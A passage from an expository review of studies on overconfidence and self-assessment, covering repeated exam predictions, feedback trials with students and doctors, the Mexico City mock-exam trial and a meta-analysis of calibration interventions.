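Greater expertise seems to help somewhat. Practising doctors were less likely than pre-medical students to claim knowledge of the invented drug mebamectin, and people who did better on knowledge tests overclaimed less. But Atir and Dunning describe this benefit as modest compared with how much more people overclaim when they feel like experts. The comparison of doctors with students also doesn't show that experience made the doctors more careful, since careful students may be more likely to become doctors.

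### Skills that fade faster than confidence

Even if training removes overconfidence at first, people may later forget part of the skill. In *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* (2023), Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues taught medical students in Zurich to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The students took a test, learned a three-point checklist and took a second test. They then practised on images with the correct diagnoses, took a third test straight afterwards and took a fourth after a delay. Half also learned why each point on the checklist is a warning sign. The tests gave no feedback.

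For some images, students rated their confidence on a four-step scale. Beeler and colleagues converted the lowest rating to a 50% chance of being right and the highest to 100%. This table shows where average confidence differed significantly from accuracy. "Neither" means no significant difference.

| Images | First test | After checklist | After practice | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New in each test | Overconfident | Neither | Neither | Overconfident |
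| Repeated in every test, diagnosis never shown: checklist only | Overconfident | Overconfident | Overconfident | Overconfident |
| Repeated in every test, diagnosis never shown: checklist and reasons | Overconfident | Overconfident | Neither | Neither |
| Shown with the diagnosis during practice | | | Neither | Underconfident |

On new images, overconfidence disappeared during training and then came back. This looks like the drift back that Zimmermann found a month after feedback on an intelligence test, but it could happen without anyone changing their opinion of themselves. Suppose a student gets 55% of the images right before training and thinks she gets 65% right. Training raises both figures to 75%. By the delayed test she has forgotten some of what she learned and gets only 67% right, but still thinks she gets 75% right. She is now overconfident by 8 points, although her self-estimate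 hasn't changed since training ended.

Accuracy on new images fell between the third test and the delayed test, so forgetting could explain the return of overconfidence. The new images also differed between tests, so the last set may have been harder.

On the same delayed test, however, the students were underconfident about images they had studied during practice. They seem to have underestimated how much better they were at diagnosing familiar images than new ones. Many participants in the laboratory training experiments similarly adjusted their confidence too little between easy and hard questions.

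The first test may have exaggerated the students' overconfidence, because the confidence scale could not go below 50%. Beeler and colleagues measured confidence only on images of medium difficulty. On new images of this kind, the two groups got only 49% and 33% right, and the second score is worse than guessing. Even students who chose "not confident at all" for every image would have counted as overconfident on average. Part of the improvement after the checklist may therefore reflect the scale rather than better self-knowledge.

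Teaching the reasons behind the checklist seemed to help on the repeated images, where only the students who learned the reasons improved significantly and only they stopped being overconfident. This fits Kruger and Dunning's idea that competence brings better self-assessment, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on these images. The later results are also less certain because only 81 of the 125 students who finished the training took the delayed test.

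The delay between training and testing may matter. Pusic and colleagues found substantial overconfidence two weeks after training. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (2026) found that after six months, people judged their performance adequately or even more accurately than before. The paper compares the two results and suggests that skill may fade faster than confidence at first, with confidence catching up later. If so, overconfidence after forgetting would be temporary rather than a permanent return to old beliefs. But the two studies also used different methods, and neither tested the same people at both delays.

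### A semester of physics

In *The effect of research-based instruction in introductory physics*, Bates, Galloway and colleagues compared students' self-estimates at the beginning and end of a real course. First-year students at the University of Edinburgh took the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, before teaching began, and the final exam fourteen weeks later. After each test, they estimated the score they had just achieved. The course emphasised discussion and problem-solving.

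On the first test, 167 students estimated their scores. The lowest-scoring quarter greatly overestimated theirs, while students in the upper quarters tended to underestimate theirs. Only 56 of the students also estimated their exam scores. Among these, students from the lowest quarter on the first test overestimated their scores far less on the exam and no longer differed significantly from the others.

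This pattern would appear if the course had taught weak students to judge themselves better, but regression to the mean would also produce it. Some students may also have improved more than their classmates during the semester. Only 56% of the students originally in the lowest quarter were still there on the exam, and 11% had moved into the highest.

Bates and colleagues therefore grouped students again by their exam scores. The new lowest quarter still overestimated themselves, though by less than the lowest quarter had on the first test. This is a fairer comparison, because both groups did badly on the test they were judging. But it compares different people on different kinds of test, and scores on a multiple-choice test may be easier or harder to estimate than scores on a written exam. On average, all 56 students went from slightly overestimating their scores to slightly underestimating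 them, but the change was not statistically significant.

(The article is also unclear about how many weak students gave both estimates. One table lists 16 in the original lowest quarter, but the percentages in another fit a group of nine.)

The researchers also asked students to estimate their scores when they retook the mechanics test after the course, but could not use these estimates because full marks had become the most common score. Students with full marks can't overestimate their score, so they would have looked well calibrated or underconfident regardless of what they had learned about their own ability.

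The course had no comparison group, and many students never gave a second estimate. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that students might have become better judges of their work just by getting used to university. The course may have helped a little, but the results are not strong evidence that it did.

### Learning a skill and learning how good one is

Learning a skill improves a person's results, while learning one's level of skill brings the self-estimate closer to those results. Suppose a student scores 40 out of 100 and thinks she scored 55, so she overestimates herself by 15 points. A course then raises her score to 60. Her overestimation on the next test depends on how much she thinks she has improved:

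| Her self-estimate after the course | Signed bias |
|---|---|
| Stays at 55 | −5 |
| Rises by half as much as her score, to 65 | +5 |
| Rises as much as her score, to 75 | +15 |
| Rises by half as much again as her score, to 85 | +25 |

In the first row, she has become better calibrated without changing her opinion of herself. In the third, she has learned physics but misjudges her level as much as before, like the art students who heard Stone and Opel's lecture. The last row resembles the beginner's bubble.

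Kruger and Dunning's training lowered students' self-estimates, while much other teaching has raised confidence. One reason is that Kruger and Dunning asked students about a test they had already finished, so learning more logic could not change the score they were estimating. They did not give a second test to find out whether students would judge their ability accurately after the training. Someone who judges her current ability must also estimate how much she has gained, and a lesson can easily leave her overestimating that gain.

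Practical training can leave the same gap. In *Designing and Implementing a Simulation-Based Pediatric Trauma Training Program* (2026), more than 80% of the trainees felt able to teach the course, while only a minority of their instructors thought they were ready. The paper also recorded problems during the practical sessions with applying tourniquets, placing airway devices and adjusting drug doses for a child's weight. The instructors' opinions are not a perfect measure of ability, but these errors suggest that the trainees were too optimistic.

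Some programmes try to teach people to monitor themselves as well as to perform better. *Developing Midlife Metacognitive Strategy Training (M-MCST) program* (2026) reports a small trial with middle-aged adults. The median gap between predicted and actual performance fell from 5 to 1.5 in the trained group and from 6 to 3 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for where people started. But the trained group's recall also improved more. If these people first predicted scores that were too high, better recall would have narrowed the gap even if their predictions had stayed the same.

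## Students who predict one exam after another

A course with several exams closely resembles an experiment on repeated feedback. Students predict their score on an exam, sit it, learn the result and predict the next one. The series can last for months, and students have more reason to care about their scores than about trivia questions in a laboratory because the scores count towards their grades.

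The main weakness of these studies is that every student receives scores, so there is usually no group without feedback. If overestimation shrinks during a course, students may have learned from their scores, but the exams may also have become easier, or the weakest students may have left.

### Thirteen exams without improvement

Foster and colleagues studied an unusually long series of 13 exams, given roughly weekly in an introductory educational psychology course. Students predicted their score before each exam and learned the result immediately afterwards. Their overconfidence did not decline. *Changes in metacognitive monitoring accuracy in an introductory physics course* (Morphew, 2020) reports that it even grew on average, but that the growth may have been limited to students who were less overconfident at the start.

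Foster and colleagues also compared how much students relied on their previous score when making a prediction with how much they should have. Students' predictions were unrelated to their previous scores, although those scores were nearly unbiased predictors of their next scores.

A student could therefore have removed most of her overconfidence by predicting her previous score. Suppose her true level is steady and luck moves each score by about 10 points. Predicting her previous score would be right on average but would typically miss by about 14 points, because luck affects both exams. Predicting the average of twelve past scores would typically miss by 10.4 points, close to the 10 points that luck on the next exam would cause anyway.

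A weak link between the last score and the next prediction can be reasonable. A student who predicts the average of her past twelve scores gives the latest one a weight of one twelfth, so one bad exam hardly changes her prediction. But her predictions would be close to her usual score, while Foster's students predicted scores that were too high.

Firm expectations don't explain this result well either. In the Bayesian benchmark, even a student who gives her initial expectation as much weight as ten exam results loses more than half of her overestimation after twelve exams, whereas Foster's students showed no decline.

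The students may have forgotten their earlier scores, or they may have remembered them and predicted different ones. Forgetting seems less likely with weekly exams, since about three quarters of the Baltimore schoolchildren in Roy-Chowdhury's data correctly recalled a middling grade a month or two later.

### Low performers over four exams

In *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023) followed 110 students taking a psychology course online and 66 taking it in a classroom. Just before each of four exams, students predicted their letter grade and rated their confidence in that prediction from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the predicted grades to points out of 100.

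The researchers sorted students into quarters by their average score on all four exams. The whole-class figures in this table are averages of the published results for the quarters.

| | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 | Exam 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, lowest quarter: prediction | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| Online, lowest quarter: score | 68.9 | 71.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Online, lowest quarter: overestimation | 15.1 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
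| Online, whole class: overestimation | 9.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Classroom, lowest quarter: prediction | 86.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Classroom, lowest quarter: score | 65.4 | 60.8 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Classroom, lowest quarter: overestimation | 21.1 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 13.2 |
| Classroom, whole class: overestimation | 13.4 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Karaca and colleagues conclude that low performers' calibration stayed largely stable while the class as a whole improved slightly. Their figures look somewhat better than that. Overestimation fell by more than half in both classes, and by about 4 and 8 points in the lowest quarters. They found no significant difference in how much the lowest and highest quarters changed. That doesn't show that the lowest quarters stayed the same, and with only 28 and 16 students in these groups, a real improvement would be hard to detect.

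In the online class, most of the improvement came from higher scores, since the average prediction fell by less than 2 points. In the classroom, the average prediction fell by 4.5 points and the average score rose by 3.6, so students there seem to have lowered their expectations.

Low performers still adjusted their predictions slowly. Classroom students in the lowest quarter predicted 79 on the fourth exam, as if their original expectation had the weight of six or seven exams. If they had given it the weight of one exam, they would have predicted about 69. Online students in the lowest quarter predicted as if their original expectation had the weight of about 13 exams.

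Their confidence in their predictions hardly changed either. The lowest quarter's average rating went from 2.96 to 3.04 online and from 3.00 to 2.81 in the classroom, on a scale where 3 means "moderately confident". Karaca and colleagues had reasoned that if students were only stating the grade they hoped for, they would become less sure of it after several disappointments. They therefore think these students really did expect to do well.

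However, most students chose ratings near the middle of the scale, so a change would be hard to see, and such ratings may partly reflect a person's general temperament. A student who lowers her prediction may also have good reason to be as sure of it as she was of the old one.

Students could look up their grades, and most did, but nobody showed them how far off their predictions had been. Karaca and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which students lowered their predictions straight after feedback, but the predictions became inaccurate again over time. Zimmermann found a similar drift back after a month. This drift could help explain why a student who is shocked by one result is optimistic again by the next exam.

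Other courses have produced mixed results for low performers. In Morphew's physics course, some students' predictions became more accurate, but those of low performers tended not to. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* describes a biology course with four exams in which the lowest-performing students became less overconfident over the semester.

### A large correction in Prague

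Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009), in *How to undo biased self-assessments*, found a much larger improvement among about 50 students at CERGE-EI, a graduate school of economics in Prague. The students had come from many countries for a preparatory semester, after which the school admitted only the best. They predicted their microeconomics midterm score in the first week and again just before the exam in week 5, then their final exam score in week 9. Each time, the student with the most accurate prediction won 500 Czech crowns, about five hours' average pay.

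| | Midterm, predicted in week 1 | Midterm, predicted in week 5 | Final, predicted in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 74.4 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Average score | 40.5 | 40.5 | 44.3 |
| Average overestimation | 33.4 | 29.2 | 14.3 |
| Average overplacement (percentile points) | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Rise in prediction per extra point scored | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

(The overestimates differ slightly from the gaps between the averages because a few students made a prediction but did not sit the exam, or the reverse.)

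Overestimation halved between the midterm and the final, mostly because students lowered their predictions. After one midterm, the average prediction fell from 70.7 to 59.2. A student who weighted her expectation and her midterm score equally would have predicted about 56, so the class average was close to the Bayesian benchmark.

The last row of the table shows how well the predictions separated strong students from weak ones. They barely did in week 1 but did much better by week 5, even though nobody had yet received an exam result. Krajč and colleagues attribute the improvement to what students had learned from homework, class discussions and each other.

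The least skilled students' estimates improved most. The lower half of the class gave much lower estimates of their rank by the end, while the upper half barely changed theirs. But the lowest quarter still ranked themselves far too high, and nobody in the class placed themselves in the bottom fifth. Krajč and colleagues suggest that weak students may have been unwilling to accept their position, or afraid that the instructor would see their answers.

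These students may have learned more about the exams than about themselves. In week 1 they did not know how hard the school's exams were or how strictly the instructor marked. An average score of 40 must have surprised almost everyone, and in Moore and Healy's model, an unexpectedly hard test makes even sensible people overestimate their scores. Once students know the standard, much of the error should disappear. Foster's students may have had less to learn about their exams, though they had many more chances to learn it.

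Krajč (2008), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, mentions a pilot study with the 2004 class, in which low performers' overestimation also shrank towards the end of the semester.

A small laboratory experiment with the same students partly makes up for the lack of a comparison group. In weeks 1 and 9, the students added numbers and compared the populations of countries, then estimated their scores and ranks. Before the second round, a randomly chosen half learned how they had done in the first round and how that compared with the group. In the second round, these students ranked themselves about 2 percentile points too high on average for the sums, while the others ranked themselves 16 points too high. For the population questions, the average overestimates were 0 and 20 points.

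Feedback did less to correct students' estimates of their scores on the sums. Students got better at adding between the two rounds but overestimated how much better. In the first round, when nobody had feedback, the students who would later get it overestimated their scores by about 0.6 sums. In the second round, they overestimated by 1.0, while students without feedback overestimated by about 1.9. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 25 students.

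### A school year of French exams

*Reflection on exam grades to improve calibration of secondary school students* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement, but most of it was not a reduction in overestimation. The study followed 219 Dutch pupils, aged 14 on average, for a school year. After each French exam, pupils estimated their grade on a scale from 1 to 10. When the teacher returned the exams about a week later, some classes only received their grades, others also calculated the difference between the grade and their estimate, and a third set calculated the difference and reflected on the reasons for any error.

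At the start, pupils' grade estimates were off by about one grade point on average, and this absolute error shrank by about 0.03 points per exam. The extra tasks made no detectable difference. This fits the second experiment by Ngai and Gilbert, in which telling people the direction of their error added nothing once they had made a prediction and seen the result. But a quarter of the pupils who were supposed to explain a large error wrote nothing, so they may not have reflected much.

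On the first exam, the pupils underestimated their grades by 0.2 points on average, and this gap did not change significantly over the year. Both their grades and their estimates rose by about 0.05 points per exam. Among third-year pupils, who had mostly underestimated themselves, estimates moved up towards their grades. Nederhand and colleagues report that first-year pupils became less overconfident, but the trend in their regression table is only 0.03 points per exam and could easily be due to chance.

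It is also unclear whether making estimates caused the improvement. All the classes made them, so Nederhand and colleagues used the same pupils' German and maths exams as a comparison. Pupils estimated their grades in those subjects only at the start and end of the year, and their absolute errors did not shrink significantly. But the average error in German fell from 1.15 to 1.03, a drop of 0.12. A pupil whose error in French shrank by 0.03 with each of five further exams would have improved by 0.15, only slightly more. Having only two measurements may explain why the drop in German was not significant.

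The German exams provide better evidence about overestimation. Pupils overestimated their German grades by 0.69 points at the start of the year and by 0.32 at the end, a statistically significant drop. Their grades stayed at about 6.1, so their estimates must have fallen by about 0.4 points. Between the two exams, they received ordinary German grades but no help in reflecting on them. However, they also practised estimating their French grades all year, and the two German exams may have differed in how hard they seemed.

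### When one exam is a poor guide to the next

Changes in exam content could explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Each of Foster's exams covered a separate topic, so a student who did badly on one could tell herself that the next would suit her better. This may have convinced her to ignore her score, even though past scores predicted later ones without much bias. In Rose and Windschitl's trivia competitions, players also learned little when the topics changed every round.

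Magnus and Peresetsky (2018), in *Grade Expectations*, suggest this explanation after finding that students in their own course did adjust. The course was second-year statistics at a Moscow college, where each exam built on earlier material. The data include complete records for 592 students over five years. Halfway through each of three exams, students forecast their total score out of 100 and earned an extra point if they came within 3 points. The table below shows the average forecast minus the average score.

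| Year | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | −4.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| 2012 | +9.2 | +8.4 | −3.6 |
| 2013 | +5.1 | −7.0 | +2.7 |
| 2014 | −5.5 | +10.7 | −0.2 |
| 2015 | +10.8 | +5.9 | −1.1 |
| All students | +2.9 | +4.1 | −0.2 |

Exam difficulty can easily hide the effect of feedback in a single class. Between the first two exams in 2013, the average score rose from 34 to 48, and students went from overestimating themselves to underestimating themselves. In 2014, the average fell from 40 to 27, and students did not expect the drop. A researcher who had studied only those two 2014 exams would have concluded that feedback makes students overconfident.

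By the third exam, however, forecasts were fairly accurate every year. Scores changed about as much between the second and third exams as between the first and second, so the third score was not simply easier to predict from the previous one. Students seem to have become better at predicting their scores from the half of the exam they had already seen.

These students also used their earlier results. Magnus and Peresetsky estimated how forecasts and scores on the third exam depended on previous exams, allowing for homework and first-year grades:

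| For every 10 points more on | Third forecast rose by | Third score rose by |
|---|---|---|
| Exam 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Exam 2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

Students relied too much on the older exam and too little on the newer one, but the combined weight they gave the two was almost exactly right. Foster's students gave their previous score no detectable weight when predicting the next one.

Even when students receive no scores, overestimation can shrink if the tests are alike. Kelemen, Winningham and Weaver (2007), in *Repeated Testing Sessions and Scholastic Aptitude in College Students' Metacognitive Accuracy*, had undergraduates study 20 Swahili words a week for five weeks. After studying each word, students rated how likely they were to remember its meaning, and a few minutes later they took a test. The lists were equally difficult, and students remembered about a third of the words every week. But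 their confidence fell, and they were significantly less overconfident in the last three weeks than in the first week. They could presumably tell during each test how many words they had forgotten.

Students with low scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, also became less overconfident, but they were more overconfident than high scorers throughout.

### The grade students hope for

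Students may also predict the grade they want, regardless of their last grade. In *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom*, Serra and DeMarree (2016) asked 485 psychology students what grade they realistically wanted on their final exam and what they thought they would get. On average, students who scored below 70 wanted 90, predicted 84 and got 58, while those who scored 90 or more wanted 93.5, predicted 91 and got 94.

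Among students with the same score, those who wanted a grade 10 points higher predicted a score 7.6 points higher. Among students who wanted the same grade, those who later scored 10 points higher predicted a score only 1.1 points higher. Even when students predicted their grade for the whole course, most of which they had already earned, their predictions were more strongly related to the grade they wanted than to the grade they got.

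This could explain why low performers overestimate themselves most. If nearly everyone wants about 90 and predicts a little less, the students who score 58 will be furthest from their predictions. It could also explain why overestimation lasts, because students still want a good grade after getting a bad one.

But the evidence doesn't show that wishes cause predictions. Nobody randomly changed what students wanted, and the word "realistically" gave them a reason to consider their expectations. A student who expects 75 may say she wants 80 because 95 seems out of reach, in which case her expectation would have produced her wish.

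Serra and DeMarree then followed 60 students through four exams in a research methods course. Students stated the grade they wanted before each exam and estimated their score right after it. Their estimates still tracked the grades they wanted, and Serra and DeMarree found no sign that students learned from earlier errors. The grades students wanted fell by about 2 points per exam. Since estimates changed by about half as much as desired grades, this drop would lower estimates by only about 1 point per exam.

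However, there was little average error to correct. Students overestimated their scores by 1.1 points on the first exam and 2.6 on the second, and underestimated them by 1.7 on the third. They made these estimates just after answering the questions, which usually makes estimates more accurate. Foster's and Karaca's students predicted their scores before the exam, when they could still imagine doing well.

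### Rewards, missing students and luck

If students state their hopes because accuracy doesn't matter to them, rewarding accurate predictions should help. The Prague students could win money and the Moscow students could gain a point, and both groups became more accurate. But these courses differed from Foster's in many other ways, and none of the studies compared students with and without a reward in the same course. Krajč and colleagues varied feedback rather than rewards in their laboratory experiment because earlier work by Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson suggested that feedback matters more.

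Rewards can also distort predictions. In Moscow, students needed 25 points on the third exam to pass the course, and the extra point for an accurate forecast could lift a 24 to a 25. Some weak students therefore forecast 24 or 25 in case they fell one point short. Magnus and Peresetsky excluded forecasts of 25 or less from their main analyses for this reason.

Missing students are a problem in several of these studies. In Prague, 51 students both predicted and sat the midterm, but only 45 did both for the final. If those who left were the most overconfident, the class would seem to improve without anyone learning. But their absence could not explain most of the change. Losing six students who had each overestimated themselves by 60 points would have lowered the average overestimate only from 29 to 25, and it fell to 14.

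In Serra and DeMarree's research methods course, missing students had the opposite effect. The lowest of the four exam scores did not count, so 40 students skipped the last exam, mostly because they were satisfied with their grades. The 19 who took it and gave complete answers overestimated their scores by 6.3 points, far more than the class had on any earlier exam. They were probably students who still needed a better grade, so the jump doesn't show that individual students became more overconfident.

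Regression to the mean can make low performers appear to improve if researchers select them by their first exam. Karaca and colleagues instead sorted students by their average over all four exams, so bad luck should inflate the lowest quarter's overestimation by about the same amount on each exam. This would make these students look more overconfident than they are, but it would not make their overestimation shrink. Regression to the mean also cannot explain why predictions fell across a whole class, as they did in Prague.

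## Trials in schools and clinics, and the pooled results

Most studies of exam series lack a group without feedback, which a randomised trial provides. Researchers give feedback to a randomly chosen group, while the others do the same tasks at the same times without it. Practice, changes in difficulty and regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the feedback is probably the cause.

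### Pupils who improved without feedback

Raaijmakers, Baars and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of self-assessment feedback on self-assessment and task-selection accuracy*, studied 108 Dutch pupils, aged 14 on average, who were learning to solve five-step genetics problems. The pupils first watched videos of people solving such problems and judging their own work. They then solved three practice problems and three test problems, and after each one estimated how many steps they had got right.

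During practice, one group learned after each estimate whether the estimate was correct and how many steps they had got right. A second group also saw which steps were right, and a third received no feedback. Nobody received feedback during the test.

| Steps out of five | No feedback | Told how many were right | Also told which were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: self-estimate | 3.79 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
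| Practice: score | 3.15 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Practice: signed bias | +0.64 | +0.42 | +0.62 |
| Test: self-estimate | 3.78 | 3.25 | 3.59 |
| Test: score | 3.71 | 3.32 | 3.47 |
| Test: signed bias | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Test: absolute error | 0.96 | 1.59 | 1.13 |

Overestimation almost disappeared in all three groups because scores rose with practice while self-estimates hardly changed. Since this also happened in the first group, the decline is not evidence that the feedback worked.

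The feedback did not make individual self-estimates more accurate either. Pupils who learned only how many steps were right had significantly larger absolute errors in their self-estimates on the test than pupils without feedback. Those who also learned which steps were right did not differ significantly from either group.

Raaijmakers and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lowered their self-estimates without looking more closely at their work, since 73% of the feedback messages told them that their estimate was wrong. They also wondered whether pupils needed to see the correct answers. In a second experiment, with 110 pupils, both feedback groups saw the correct answers, and one group also compared them with their own. On the test, the average absolute error was 0.87 steps without feedback, 0.75 with feedback and the correct answers, and 0.88 when pupils also made the comparison. These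 differences were not significant.

Pupils had only three feedback messages to learn from, and each experiment had to fit into one lesson. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 93 of the 204 pupils because they did not finish in time.

*Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration* (Lee, Stinar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result from a randomised trial of an AI-powered tool that trains college students to predict their own learning. Among the 133 participants, learning gains were 8.9% higher with the tool than in the control group. Among overconfident students, calibration improved by 4.1% more with the tool, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = .049).

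The control group is especially useful because regression to the mean would make overconfident students look better calibrated the next time, even without the tool. But the students with the tool also learned more, so they may have become better calibrated because their scores rose towards their self-estimates.

### Telling pupils their mock-exam scores in Mexico City

A much larger trial did lower pupils' self-estimates. Nearly 300,000 pupils a year apply to public high schools in the Mexico City area through a single admissions system. They must rank schools before taking the admission exam, so they choose without knowing their score.

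Bobba and Frisancho (2022), in *Self-perceptions about academic achievement*, gave a mock version of the exam to one ninth-grade class in each of 90 schools in poor neighbourhoods. In 44 randomly chosen schools, interviewers then privately told each pupil their score out of 128 and showed them the average for their class and for the previous year's applicants. Pupils in the other 46 schools did not learn their scores.

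Pupils stated their expectations by dividing 20 beans among six score ranges, so ten beans on one range meant a 50% chance of scoring in it. The 2,544 pupils with complete records expected an average of 74 points on the mock exam but scored about 60. Only 8% scored in a higher range than they had expected. Almost 70% of those who scored 40 or less had given themselves some chance of scoring 85 or more.

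*Perceived Ability and School Choices*, by Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana, reports that pupils without feedback still expected to score 14.7 points above their mock score when interviewers asked them again. Pupils who had just learned their mock score expected to score 6.5 points above it. After allowing for differences in achievement between pupils, feedback lowered the expected score by 6.9 points. The rest of the difference between the groups probably arose because pupils in the feedback schools did slightly better on the mock exam by chance.

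So the feedback removed about half of the overestimation. Judging by their beans, pupils were unsure of their score by about 17 points in either direction, while the mock score predicted the real one to within about 11 points. By Bayes's rule, a rational pupil would then have closed roughly 70% of the gap. Pupils therefore changed their minds too little, as Zimmermann's participants did straight after feedback.

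Just taking the three-hour mock exam taught pupils very little about their own ability. Those who did not learn their score put hardly any more beans on the correct range afterwards than before. This is surprising, since people usually estimate their score more accurately after a test than before it. However, interviewers questioned these pupils one or two weeks after the mock exam, when they may have forgotten how it felt, and asked about the official exam instead.

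#### Who changed their minds most

Weaker pupils had overestimated themselves more and lowered their expectations more. Feedback reduced the expected score by about 9.8 points for pupils one standard deviation below average in achievement and by about 4.0 points for those one standard deviation above.

But weaker pupils also adjusted less fully to the feedback. It raised the probability that pupils assigned to the correct score range by 14 percentage points for those below the median and 19 points for those above it. The lowest scorers seem to have treated a mock score of 40 or less as a sign that they would get between 40 and 70 on the real exam. The estimates behind this are imprecise, and the pupils had some reason for optimism, because scores on the real exam were about 5 points higher on average than on the mock.

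The remaining overestimation was therefore smaller when measured against the real exam. Pupils without feedback expected about 10 points more than they got, and pupils with feedback expected about 3 points more. The mock score is the stricter comparison because interviewers had asked pupils how they would do if they took the exam that day.

Bobba and Frisancho found no sign that pupils who were less sure of their original expectations responded more to the feedback, although they should have.

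#### What happened after the interview

Interviewers asked pupils for their new expectations in the same interview as the feedback, so the trial does not show whether self-estimates later drifted back. The feedback influenced which schools pupils entered, which suggests they still took it into account when they ranked their choices. With each additional standard deviation of achievement, the chance of entering a technical or vocational school, apart from the most selective ones, fell by 14 percentage points in the feedback group and by 8 points in the other group.

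Bobba and colleagues also looked at graduation three years later. Among pupils one standard deviation below average, feedback raised the share who graduated on time by an estimated 5.4 percentage points. This estimate is quite uncertain, and the average effect across all pupils was not significant. Still, the results show no sign of the harm that Roy-Chowdhury's simulation predicted from reminding pupils of their bad grades. This may be because pupils in Mexico City could use the bad news straight away to choose a school that suited them.

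### Doctors who learn the correct diagnosis

Doctors usually get much less feedback than pupils, because they may never hear whether a diagnosis was right. Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, tested whether a little feedback would make doctors and students better judges of their own diagnoses. They gave 42 medical specialists and 43 second-year medical students three written cases. About half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback and rated their confidence.

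The researchers scored both diagnoses and confidence as 0, 0.5 or 1, and measured error as the absolute difference between the two. On the new cases, the average error was 0.18 for people who had received feedback and 0.26 for those who had not, a barely significant difference (p = .049). Both groups had an accuracy of 0.79 over all six cases, so the feedback had improved people's confidence ratings rather than their diagnoses. But absolute errors do not show whether people became less overconfident or less underconfident.

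The cases were easy, so people may have learned only that they usually got them right. If they were as accurate on the new cases as on all six, someone who claimed high confidence every time would have had an average error of about 0.21, lower than that of the group without feedback.

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tested the idea again with harder cases. They gave 12 cases to 69 doctors in their first year of general practice training. After each case, a randomly chosen half compared their own diagnosis with the correct one.

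| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Confidence (1 to 9) | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Confidence when right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Signed bias | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Feedback did not affect accuracy. It seems to have lowered confidence a little. Overestimation fell by about a third, but with so few doctors this drop could easily have been due to chance. The average absolute error did not improve.

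The doctors became more cautious mainly about the diagnoses they had got right. Without feedback, they were 1.2 points more confident when right than when wrong, and with feedback this gap shrank to 0.8 points. In an exploratory analysis, Kuhn and colleagues found that feedback made doctors significantly more underconfident on cases they had diagnosed correctly. They suggest that seeing their mistakes made the doctors more cautious in general, much as calibration feedback made Stone and Opel's art students more cautious.

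Absolute error is also a poor measure of such a change. If people are right about half the time, a general drop in confidence reduces the error on wrong answers and increases it about as much on right ones. The doctors could therefore have become less overconfident on average without improving on this measure. Their confidence was not very informative to begin with, since a doctor who claimed no confidence in any diagnosis would also have had an average error of about 0.42.

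A later trial taught people to make better diagnoses as well. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, asked Dutch medical students who were about to start clinical internships to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. After each one, some were told whether they were right, others were told the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it, and a third group got no feedback. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback, choosing each time from the same five options. In total, 116 students finished the trial.

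| Results on the new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Difference (points) | +8 | −1 | −4 |

(Students rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the table treats a rating of 10 as 100%.)

Only students who received no feedback were overconfident. Feedback raised confidence by about 6 points, but accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, which is why the overconfidence disappeared. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether students had become better at judging their performance.

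The study measured calibration by how well students' average confidence matched their average accuracy, on a scale from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Calibration was 0.05 for students who got no feedback, 0.12 for those who learned whether they were right, and 0.19 for those who also got explanations. On difficult X-rays, it was 0.02 or less in every group. Even after 20 rounds of feedback, students' confidence was not a good guide to which of them were accurate, especially on difficult X-rays.

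### Combining the results of many trials

Trials as small as these can miss a real effect or show a false one by chance. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many trials. Because studies use different scales, it converts each result to a common measure such as g, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose students' predictions are off by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A g of 0.25 would mean that an intervention reduced the average error from 12 points to 10.

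*Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies with a total of 3,219 people. The studies tested ways to help people judge more accurately how well they had solved, or would solve, problems in subjects such as maths and science. The average effect was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.37.

| Type of intervention | Studies | g | 95% confidence interval |
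|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to think about problem-solving strategies | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Work on the whole problem, such as extra practice | 9 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
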